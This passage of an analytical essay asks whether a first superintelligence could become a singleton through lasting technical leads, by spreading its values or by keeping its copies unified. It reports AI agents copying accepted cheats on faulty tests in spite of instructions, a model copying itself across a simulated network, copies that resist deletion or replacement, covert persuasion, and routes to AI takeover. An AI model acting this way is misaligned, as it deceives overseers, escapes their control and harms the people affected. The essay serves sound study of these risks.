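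The project would also have needed 300 ideas before progress sped up, because it would have needed a 30-year lead at 10 ideas a year. Faster progress shortens both the lead a project needs for domination and the lead it has by the same factor, so the project must still multiply its hoard of ideas by ten. Kokotajlo concludes that if the leader produces only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

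The share of its new ideas that the leader produces itself makes a big difference. In the table, the leader starts 30 ideas ahead and gains 100 a year, some of them its own secrets and the rest public. The follower gains the same public ideas and also finds five secret ones of its own each year.

| Leader's new ideas found in-house | Idea lead after 3 years | Clock-time lead after 3 years | Time until the idea lead reaches 300 |
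|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 6 months | 54 years |
| 30% | 105 | 17 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 165 | 3 years | 6 years |

If everything happened another ten times faster, the times in the last column would fall to about five years, 13 months and seven months. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* guesses that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage. The middle row supports that guess only at the faster pace. The table somewhat understates the leader's advantage because it doesn't account for how a project with more ideas finds new ones faster. It also treats all ideas as equally valuable, but a single secret about how to train AI might be worth more than a hundred public results.

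After the correction, Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in the past. He expected technology to speed up more than leaks and spying would, but he was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

### Copying, distillation and reverse engineering

Davidson considers the spread of technology a strong objection to his own argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Followers can start from the leader's results instead of making the discoveries themselves. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed.

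Even an announcement can help competitors. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more compute to answer a question. Davidson thinks this alone made such systems much easier to reproduce, because rivals then knew the approach worked. He adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

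Selling access to a model gives away more. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the original model's weights or learns how the other company trained it, but its own model acquires some of the same abilities. According to a discussion under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, hobbyists were already transferring skills from GPT-4 to versions of Meta's LLaMA models in this way. Distillation avoids the problem of Yudkowsky's apple because the two models can share a written language even if their thoughts are not similar.

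The seller can limit distillation by hiding the model's reasoning or blocking suspicious customers, but can't prevent it completely, because buyers want useful answers and rivals can train on those answers. Rivals can't learn what the model never reveals, though, so a superintelligence that sold medical advice would give away a lot about medicine and little about chip design.

Physical products are harder to protect, because a rival can buy one robot and take it apart. Davidson also expects much of the manufacturing to take place outside the leading country. Most of the world's factories and skilled workers are outside the United States, so American AI might tell workers in Germany how to build better robots with German machines. Each American company would profit from such deals, while the whole country would bear the damage to its lead. To protect that lead, the government would have to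 block sales that American companies wanted to make. A company with a monopoly on the best AI could protect its lead more easily, because it could turn down any deal that gave away too much.

### What happens to leaks when AIs hold the secrets

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that technology spreads to rivals at human speed. Suppose the leader is progressing at 100 times the normal rate and foreign engineers need six months to take apart a new product and learn to make it. By the time they succeed, the leader has made another 50 years' worth of progress, and the copied product is obsolete.

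Kokotajlo also expects fewer of the leader's secrets to leak. Today, thousands of employees know something useful to a competitor, and any of them can change jobs or reveal it in conversation. Once AIs do the research, there could be no humans who know the important secrets. A foreign government can't place a human spy in a team made up only of AIs, and Kokotajlo thinks it would be much easier to stop AIs from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people.

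Davidson asked why copying wouldn't speed up as much as inventing did, since followers would have AI too and would start with more clues. The disagreement turned out to come from different assumptions about how far the followers' AI would lag. If it is about as good as the leader's, they can copy almost as fast as the leader can invent. But by Kokotajlo's rough reading of the AI 2027 scenario, AI that is six months behind in a very fast takeoff might do research at only about a hundredth of the leader's speed. Davidson agreed that copying could then be too slow. He expects, though, that the leader's software will stop improving so quickly at some point, and that followers will then get AI of about the same quality. If building up industry took many more years, they would have time to copy the leader's remaining discoveries.

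So Kokotajlo's reply works best for a leader that is already far ahead. A company whose closest competitor was three weeks behind would gain much less from its rivals' slowness, because their AIs would be nearly as fast as its own. His point about spies also doesn't address selling and publishing, which Davidson thinks matter much more than spying and hacking. Replacing human researchers with AIs doesn't prevent discoveries from spreading in those two ways.

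It might also make a successful theft more damaging, even though leaks could become much rarer. A defecting employee takes a few ideas, but a model's weights contain much of what its developer has learned, and a thief can use them without understanding them. Kokotajlo expects the leader's AI to be very good at defending against cyberattacks, which would help, but the weights would still have to be on every machine that ran the model.

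### How far apart developers are in 2026

Public information suggests that the leading AI companies are close in capability. Cotra observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, and this still fits the latest models. In November 2026, Epoch AI found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on its index of benchmarks, although Fable did clearly better on tasks from Epoch's own work.

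The difference between two models' scores gives a very rough estimate of one's lead in time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable scored 79 percent on the standard setup of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's model scored 70.3 percent on the same setup. When the test appeared in March, no frontier model reached 1 percent. If the best score had risen evenly since then, it would have gained about ten points a month, so the 8.7-point gap between the two models would equal less than a month of progress.

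Large budgets don't guarantee a place in the leading group. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab was using almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. But in November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index, against 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, according to its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That score doesn't cover the Full version of Muse Wonder, which Meta also offers. Still, a gap that large between companies with similar compute suggests that some know-how stays inside the company that has it.

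The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leaders. Any government or company with enough chips can run them, which limits how far ahead of everyone else a leader can be. One of them is GLM-5.2, the model that copied itself across a simulated network in Anthropic's tests.

Tighter chip controls could make it harder for rivals to use the discoveries that reach them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Chinese developers would then lack the compute to stay close to the leader, even if they knew every important method.

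A mathematical result from October 2026 is more direct evidence of how long a discovery can stay exclusive. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many results in computer science depended on this hypothesis. On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which says that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input.

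Anthropic's model found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, so it can't have copied OpenAI's result. If either company had tried to keep the discovery secret, the other would have had it anyway. The idea spread even faster after publication. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

This is only one discovery, and it solved a famous problem that anyone could try. Two labs are more likely to solve the same well-known problem than to find the same obscure improvement in training. The release date also doesn't show when OpenAI's AI first found its proof, which could have been weeks before Anthropic's model found its own. But the case fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. Labs with similar models and hardware can reach the same ideas at about the same time, even when nothing leaks.

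### What unreleased models hide

The model that found Anthropic's algorithm was not publicly available. The leading labs have stronger models than the ones they release, so comparisons of public models reflect both what the labs can build and what they are willing to release.

Suppose one lab releases a model in January and a rival releases an equally good one in February, so the public gap is one month. If the first lab had used its model internally for six months before release and the rival had used its own for two, the first lab reached that level in July and the rival in December, a true gap of five months. If the rival had instead been more cautious and held its model back longer than the first lab did, the true gap could be less than a month, or the rival could have been ahead.

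A longer delay can help the leader because its researchers work with the better model while competitors work with older ones, and because competitors can't distil a model they can't query. A leader may now be pulling away, going by METR's benchmark figures of 1.9 times the old pace for Anthropic and 1.4 times for all developers. If Anthropic moved at 1.9 times the old pace and a rival at 1.4, Anthropic would extend its lead every six months by three months of progress at the old pace, which the rival would need about two months to make up. But METR acknowledges that the difference between the two figures may have other causes.

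In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, live on investment or government money, and keep their discoveries to themselves. So far, the leading companies have instead kept selling models close to their best, partly because they need the revenue. If one stopped selling them, its rivals would lose a source of training data, and outsiders could no longer tell whether it was three months or three years ahead.

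## Whether its ideas and values could spread until other agents act as one

A superintelligence could keep its technical discoveries secret and still try to spread its values. Bostrom describes two ways shared values could produce a singleton without conquest. One is convergence, in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. He counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency in a broad sense. The other is a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough agents follow it, outsiders gain by joining, and it can spread to everyone.

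### Would advanced agents converge?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues against expecting most people with power to converge on the correct moral view and act on it. That is more demanding than Bostrom's route, in which the agents could all agree on something false, but most of the essay's reasons apply to both. People agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. That agreement could end once technology supplied plenty of both, because someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible would then build very different worlds. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more. Even if superintelligent advisers corrected factual errors and bad reasoning, people who started with different values could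 still reach different conclusions.

AIs might start out thinking more alike than people do, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that models from different families often gave very similar answers. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

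Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think the published evidence doesn't establish such homogeneity. When they repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers used a river, but the rest were spread across many rarer comparisons, with no second large group. They also object to using the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline, because almost any two answers to the same prompt look alike by comparison. Even pairs of answers that expressed different ideas passed the threshold for "similar" 20 to 32 percent of the time. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Nobody collected human answers, and people might well have chosen the river too.

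Similar answers from two AI systems are weak evidence that they share goals. The systems could write the same metaphor and still disagree about which of them should control a data centre. And if AIs did converge on the same values by reasoning separately, the first superintelligence would have reached those values earlier than the others but would not have spread them.

### When a moral code pays for itself

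The moral code gives the first superintelligence more to do. Suppose that following the code costs an agent 2, in any unit, because the code forbids some profitable activities. Suppose also that an outsider would lose 10 if every other agent followed the code and refused to deal with it. If only a share *p* of the population follows the code, the outsider loses 10*p*, so joining pays when

10*p* > 2, or *p* > 20%

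| Share following the code | Outsider's loss | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| 10% | 1 | −1 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 9 | 7 |

The code dies out if fewer than 20 percent follow it, because followers do better by leaving. Once more than 20 percent follow it, each new follower puts those who stay out at a greater disadvantage, until everyone has joined.

This assumes that followers can always recognise an outsider. If they do so only half the time, the threshold doubles to 40 percent. If they do so less than a fifth of the time, an agent gains by secretly ignoring the code even when everyone else follows it, because it saves 2 and expects to lose less than 2. A superintelligence might be very good at monitoring, but it would most need to monitor other advanced AIs, which might be skilled at pretending to follow the code.

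Followers who enforce the code by refusing to trade with outsiders also give up the profits from that trade. If a follower would lose 3 by refusing to deal with everyone else, joining costs 2 + 3(1 − *p*), and the threshold rises to about 38 percent. Followers would be tempted to trade with outsiders in secret, so the code would need a penalty for that as well.

The model also assumes that everyone deals equally with everyone else. If a group of outsiders did 90 percent of its business internally, each member would lose only 1 from a boycott by the rest of the world, and none would have reason to join. Two large blocs could therefore follow different codes indefinitely.

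### Why the first fifth is hard

The code's early followers lose by joining. In a population of 1,000, their combined losses peak at 100 units per period, when 100 agents follow the code and each is 1 unit worse off than if it had stayed out. A rich superintelligence could pay them until 20 percent of the population followed the code. It could also organise a pledge under which nobody has to start until 200 agents have signed, although each would have to trust the others to keep their word. Or it could run 250 copies of itself, which would make up a fifth of the resulting 1,250 agents. But a boycott by those copies would hurt only agents that needed to deal with them. In that case the code would spread more because of the superintelligence's numbers and economic power than because of the code's own appeal.

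The figure of 20 percent follows from the chosen costs, and real thresholds vary widely. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review of research on people, gives estimates from 3.5 to 40 percent for the committed minority needed to overturn a social norm. A mathematical model fitted to one experiment on naming conventions gave about 25 percent. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that committed AI agents needed to make up only 2 percent of the population to change one convention among copies of one Llama model, but 67 percent among copies of an older one. These agents were only choosing names, so they had little reason to resist a change.

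De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested questions on which models had a preference. They told one agent at a time what all the others thought and asked it to choose between two opinions, A and B. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted nearly all the results:

P(A) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

P(A) is the chance that the agent chooses A, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The majority, m, runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. The agent's bias towards A is h, and β measures how strongly it conforms to the majority. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69 percent of the time. If nine tenths of the group support B, it chooses A only 8 percent of the time. The group would then settle with about 94 percent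 supporting B, even though every member is biased towards A.

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. On a question about gender identity, 35 stubborn agents changed the group's majority opinion, and it stayed changed after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect, because the model's own preference was too strong. A temporary campaign can therefore change a group's opinion permanently, but only where the members' own preferences are weak compared with their tendency to conform. A rival superintelligence's preferences about its central goals would probably be too strong for this.

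### Persuading people

A superintelligence could also try to win over the people who own the chips, write the laws and command the armies. AI already persuades well when people agree to talk to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more effective, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27 percent more effective. Both methods also made its claims less accurate.

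*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. In a follow-up, the debaters studied the AI that had beaten them, but it still moved ratings 4.1 points further than they did. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its advantage over these coached debaters disappeared. That advantage seems to come mainly from the number of factual claims AI can make, about 37 per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. A superintelligence might find better arguments, but it would still be limited by how fast people can read.

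AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again a median of ten months later. That is still a lasting change from a single chat, and AI can influence actions too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour in studies of 14,779 British adults, in which AI models urged people to take steps such as signing real petitions with their names and email addresses.

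Covert persuasion in everyday use worked much less well. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a custom chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert campaign was limited mainly by a lack of opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40 percent of the targeted users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

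A superintelligence that advised governments, wrote the news and kept millions of people company would have far more opportunities to persuade them. But to form a singleton this way, it would have to get people to put its goals ahead of their own when the two conflicted, and to keep doing so for years. That requires far more of them than changing their opinion about one policy, and no experiment has tested anything close to it. Opponents with their own persuasive AIs would also be arguing against the superintelligence.

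### Passing traits to other AIs through training

Other AIs could take up the leader's values without being persuaded of them. If rivals distil the leader's model by training their own on its outputs, their models might pick up some of its preferences along with its abilities. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers became fonder of owls too, even when the researchers had filtered out references to the trait. This effect, called subliminal learning, could also pass broad misbehaviour between models.

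Subliminal learning would be a good way to influence an unsuspecting rival, but it works best between nearly identical models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences and found no transfer between models from two different families, OLMo and Qwen. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, call the effect fragile. In their experiments it appeared with LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by adjusting only a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also tended to weaken or vanish when they changed the model's standing instructions between training and testing.

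Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer after retraining all the weights, and much weaker transfer between small models of different designs. They counted the training runs in which a student's preference ended up stronger than that of every student in a comparison group. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97 percent of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When they had different designs, it happened in 14 percent of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

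So number sequences mostly pass traits to models closely related to the teacher. Ordinary text may carry them further, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. All of this evidence concerns very simple traits. According to Nature Asia, the researchers who discovered the effect acknowledge that we can learn little about more complex traits from favourite animals and trees. A plan for governing the world is much more complex than such preferences, and the rival's developers would keep training the model towards their own goals.

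### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also change one another's behaviour while they work, without any new training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. Working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

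Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. When an AI reviewer did the marking and rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

This is the strongest evidence that behaviour can spread quickly among AIs, but the agents may have learned only a method. They were already trying to get their code to pass, and the cheat showed them how. Nothing suggests that they took up a teammate's goals. The influence also largely ended with the conversation, because the agents' weights had not changed. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of the others.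 When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 percent cheated, and no agent cheated on the networks' second problem.

Susceptibility also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Outside Vaid's experiments, The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes false proofs spreading through research agents' shared library. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that, in another case, the agents that picked up bad behaviour may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

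*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the spread of beliefs and goals, which is closer to what a singleton would need. Agents passed on ideas such as AI rights or the dominance of one country. Some ideas survived a chain of ten agents largely intact, but others changed. One message about American dominance turned into a message about the computer system the agents were running on. It kept spreading just as well, but it no longer served its original purpose.

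Small changes to an idea add up as agents pass it on. If each agent passes the idea to ten others, it reaches a billion agents in nine steps. If each step preserves the essential content 95 percent of the time, only 63 percent of the agents at the last step receive it intact. A superintelligence could reduce this drift by addressing every agent directly or publishing an official text. Agents that refused to listen would be harder to reach. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, several models resisted the ideas, harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all transmission. The researchers also looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no evidence that any such idea had spread very successfully there.

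### Agents that agree and still compete

Even perfect transmission of values would not guarantee a singleton. Suppose two AIs with identical values can divide 100 units of unclaimed resources evenly or race for them. Racing uses up 10 units of the racer's share. An AI that races alone takes 80 units and leaves 20 for the other, and if both race, they take 50 each. If each AI wants resources for itself, it does better by racing whatever the other does, because it ends up with 70 units instead of 50 if the other holds back, and 40 instead of 20 if the other races. So both race, and they waste 20 units between them. If both AIs wanted the resources put to the same use and didn't care who held them, neither would have a reason to race. Identical values therefore lead the two AIs to cooperate only if those values don't put each AI's own share first.

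In *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, an early mailing-list post, Bostrom (1998) wrote that a singleton has more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind. His example was that a singleton would rule out a wasteful race to colonise space. By that standard, a world in which every AI had adopted the rule "get as much as you can for yourself" would be uniform but not a singleton.

Agents with the same unselfish goal could also conflict. Two AIs that both wanted to prevent a pandemic might disagree about which laboratories to close, and each might try to take control because it thought the other was making a fatal mistake. They would need a way to settle such disputes, and each would need good evidence that the other shared its values.

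A moral code could include a procedure for settling disputes. Bostrom requires his code to be prescriptive enough to coordinate action across the whole world. "Don't steal from other followers" is easy to obey but doesn't decide who may build a power station or an army. A code that did would restrict its followers much more. In the model, raising the burden of following the code from 2 to 6 raises the threshold from 20 percent to 60 percent, and above 10 nobody would join even if everyone else had. Codes that coordinate more are therefore likely to spread less easily.

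### Would it rule, or only have started it?

If a code spread to everyone and coordinated them well enough, the world would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The agency at the top would be the whole population, and the superintelligence that wrote the code would be one follower among many. It could try to give itself a special position by writing obedience or payments to itself into the code. But if those payments cost each follower another 3, the threshold would rise from 20 percent to 50 percent. Followers would also have a reason to switch to a version without the payments, and the superintelligence could prevent this only by getting the others to shun those who switched.

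Some of Forethought's historical examples show values spreading under pressure from a stronger party. Many countries abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to. The Mormon Church ended polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. In each case the stronger party was already powerful before its values spread, and the groups that adopted its values did not merge with it into a single agent. A superintelligence strong enough to impose its values this way would already have much of the power that spreading them was supposed to give it.

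The first superintelligence would have a better chance of ruling if it kept control of something its followers needed, such as the system that decides who counts as a follower. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about persuasion. If both sides of a dispute rely on the same company's AI, the company can influence the result by deciding which positions its models will argue for. It would lose that power if the two sides could switch to another supplier.

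If a superintelligence cared about how the world's resources were used, and not about who controlled them, it could get what it wanted without ruling anyone, as long as other agents faithfully adopted its values. But it would then depend on billions of other agents to keep those values unchanged, and it would have no authority to correct them if their values drifted.

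## Whether its copies would stay a single agent

A superintelligence that relied on copies of itself wouldn't have to persuade others to join it, but the argument's fourth premise still requires the copies to act as a single agent. Identical weights don't guarantee that, since rival companies can rent the same model and set its copies to work against each other.

Identical goals don't guarantee that copies will stay a single agent either if those goals contain the word "me", as with the two AIs that raced each other for resources. Suppose there are 100 copies but only enough chips to run 60. If they all want as many theorems proved as possible, they can draw lots to decide which ones run. But if each copy's goal is "keep me running", each has a reason to push others off the chips. A developer who tested a few copies on an empty cluster would not see this conflict, because it begins only when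 chips are scarce.

### Shulman's superorganisms

The main case for unity is Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). It discusses emulations, which are software models of human brains that could do human work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent programs in general.

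Members that accept deletion make the group more productive. The group could save an emulation when it is most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Copies that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape deletion. In a fiercely competitive market, where a copy spends nearly everything it earns on renting computers, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid self-interested copies for hardware.

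Deleting copies also keeps the group loyal, because its leaders could test one saved emulation exhaustively, run copies of it for a short time, and replace each with a fresh one before experience changed its values. Shulman suggests that a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police this way, perhaps with one copy watching each resident.

An emulated person might accept deletion because they believe they would survive as another copy. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive if a machine destroyed their bodies and built exact replicas elsewhere. Others might die for a cause, as soldiers do. Shulman argues that even an emulation that cares only about its own future selves would care about both B and C if it were about to split into them. It should therefore want B and C to care equally about each other, and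 it has a reason to train itself accordingly before the split. That would solve the problem with "me" if someone anticipated it in time.

Developers can try to train an AI to accept deletion, so they might not need to persuade it. Today's language models already start each conversation from the same weights, which is partly why the cheating in Vaid's experiments mostly stopped when the conversation ended.

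Copies can also share improvements much faster than people can, because they can all use the weights from one round of training. At one byte per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under seven minutes.

### How copies grow apart

Robin Hanson replies to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees that copies trained for the same job would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but sees no reason to expect this to extend to a whole civilisation. He observes that loyalty in both biology and human organisations is strong on small scales and much weaker on large ones; a team, for example, shares values more closely than a nation does.

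His main reason is that the copies would specialise. After a year, a copy that runs a chip plant and a copy that negotiates with governments will have different memories and perhaps different training. There may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with both sets of skills. A group that allowed only short-lived copies of a single version would avoid this problem, but that version might be worse at every job than a specialist, and innovation would slow.

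Copies' values may change as they learn new skills. Current language models store their skills and preferences in the same weights, so further training for a task can change both. Hanson suspects that Shulman instead pictures a mind's values as a small file that every copy can keep unchanged while the rest of the mind adapts.

Retraining every copy centrally would keep them alike but might not preserve their original goals. If an update changed those goals slightly and every copy installed it at once, no copy with the old goals would be left to object. Updating a few copies first would be safer, but two versions would then coexist, and the older one might have a reason to resist replacement. Shulman himself warns that strong competition could push superorganisms to adopt changes that raise output but risk insanity or altered values.

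Copies that remain identical have the opposite problem, because they share blind spots. If one reviewer misses a tenth of all errors, an equally good second reviewer with independent judgement reduces that to a hundredth, but a copy of the first might miss exactly the same errors. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two firms use AI to choose among the same job applicants. If one AI studies CVs and the other studies letters, 73 percent of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69 percent if both study the same documents. For a superintelligence the harm could be much greater, since a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool them all.

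There is some evidence of this trade-off between cooperation and variety. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 276 pairs of models play eight games. Models that represented text internally in similar ways cooperated better. In a word-guessing game, the most similar pairs made about 66 percent more correct guesses than the least similar pairs. But similar pairs also produced less original stories, poems and ideas.

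### Palladium's objection

In a Palladium essay, Wolf Tivy goes further than Hanson and argues that power and thought cannot be unified in one stable agency. Any large mind or government needs specialised parts, and each part develops its own interests, as armies, cities and industries do, even if they all agree on ultimate values. Tivy thinks that outside threats are the main thing keeping the parts together. A singleton would face none, so its parts would start to compete for power. Its success would also change the world until its original values no longer fitted. Finally, he takes theorems by Gödel, Löb and others to suggest that no consistent system can fully model its own consequences, and so no agent can guarantee its own unity.

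The comparison with human institutions only partly holds. A general may want a bigger army partly because it would bring promotion and status, and nobody can reset the general's loyalties to what they were a year ago. Two copies that run rival departments could both start each week from the same saved state. They would still see different information, and each might sincerely overrate its own department's work, so some rivalry would remain, though it would be more about facts than about who gets ahead.

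The mathematical argument is too weak to support Tivy's conclusion. Those theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself, but people cooperate all the time without proof. In 2014, researchers including Yudkowsky and Christiano even used Löb's theorem to design simple programs that read each other's code and provably cooperate with their own copies. These programs were far simpler than any real AI, but they show that self-reference doesn't rule out cooperation.

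Tivy also concedes that minds and states unify for a while when they pursue a narrow aim against resistance. A superintelligence attempting a takeover would be pursuing such an aim against resistance. If he is right, its copies might stay united until they won and then split. That would be a serious problem for a singleton meant to last forever, but a much smaller one for the claim that a singleton could form quickly.

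### Can models recognise their own copies?

Copies that met without a common controller would need a way to identify one another. Current models are poor at this when researchers ask them directly. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below 90 percent when asked whether a text was their own, though a model could score 90 percent by always answering no if a tenth of the texts were its own. When the models had to name which of ten models had written a text, they did little better than chance. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that accuracy depended heavily on the test's format and the type of text. Models also tended to claim as their own whichever text they thought was better.

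Models' internal processing distinguishes their own writing more clearly. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token as they processed a text. In one comparison of five models, each was less uncertain with its own writing than with any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion, so it might be stronger still in a superintelligence. Copies could also identify one another with secret cryptographic keys, but a key wouldn't show whether the copy holding it still had the same goals.

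Copies that recognise one another might also favour one another. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they took themselves to be at the time. St. Amand and colleagues found that training a model to recognise its own text could make it favour its own answers when judging. Such favouritism might help copies stay united, but it would also make them worse at catching one another's mistakes.

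### Do they cooperate?

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether selfish models would cooperate with similar ones. They told nine models to maximise their own points in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns more points whatever the other player does, and eight of the nine models defected essentially every time.

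The researchers then added a score for how similar the other player's decision-making was. Six models went from always defecting at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating at 100 percent, and all six had switched completely by 80 percent. Their written reasoning often treated the score as the chance, *b*, that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 2*b* points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating pays when

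2*b* > 1, or *b* > 50%

By this reasoning, even copies that care only about themselves can cooperate. But it treats a player's own choice as evidence about the other's, which many decision theorists reject because cooperating doesn't cause the other player to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and not at all at 100. Whether copies of a superintelligence cooperate might therefore depend on which decision theory they learned in training.

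The models were also easy to mislead. In a further test, only two of five recognised that similarity in random coin tosses is no evidence of how another player makes decisions. Kundu and colleagues prove that exact copies who reason this way will reach the best of the outcomes in which everyone acts alike. For near-copies, the guarantee depends on the chance that all the others make the same choice, which falls as the group grows. If each other player independently has a 99 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all do is 99 percent with one other player and about 0.004 percent with 999.

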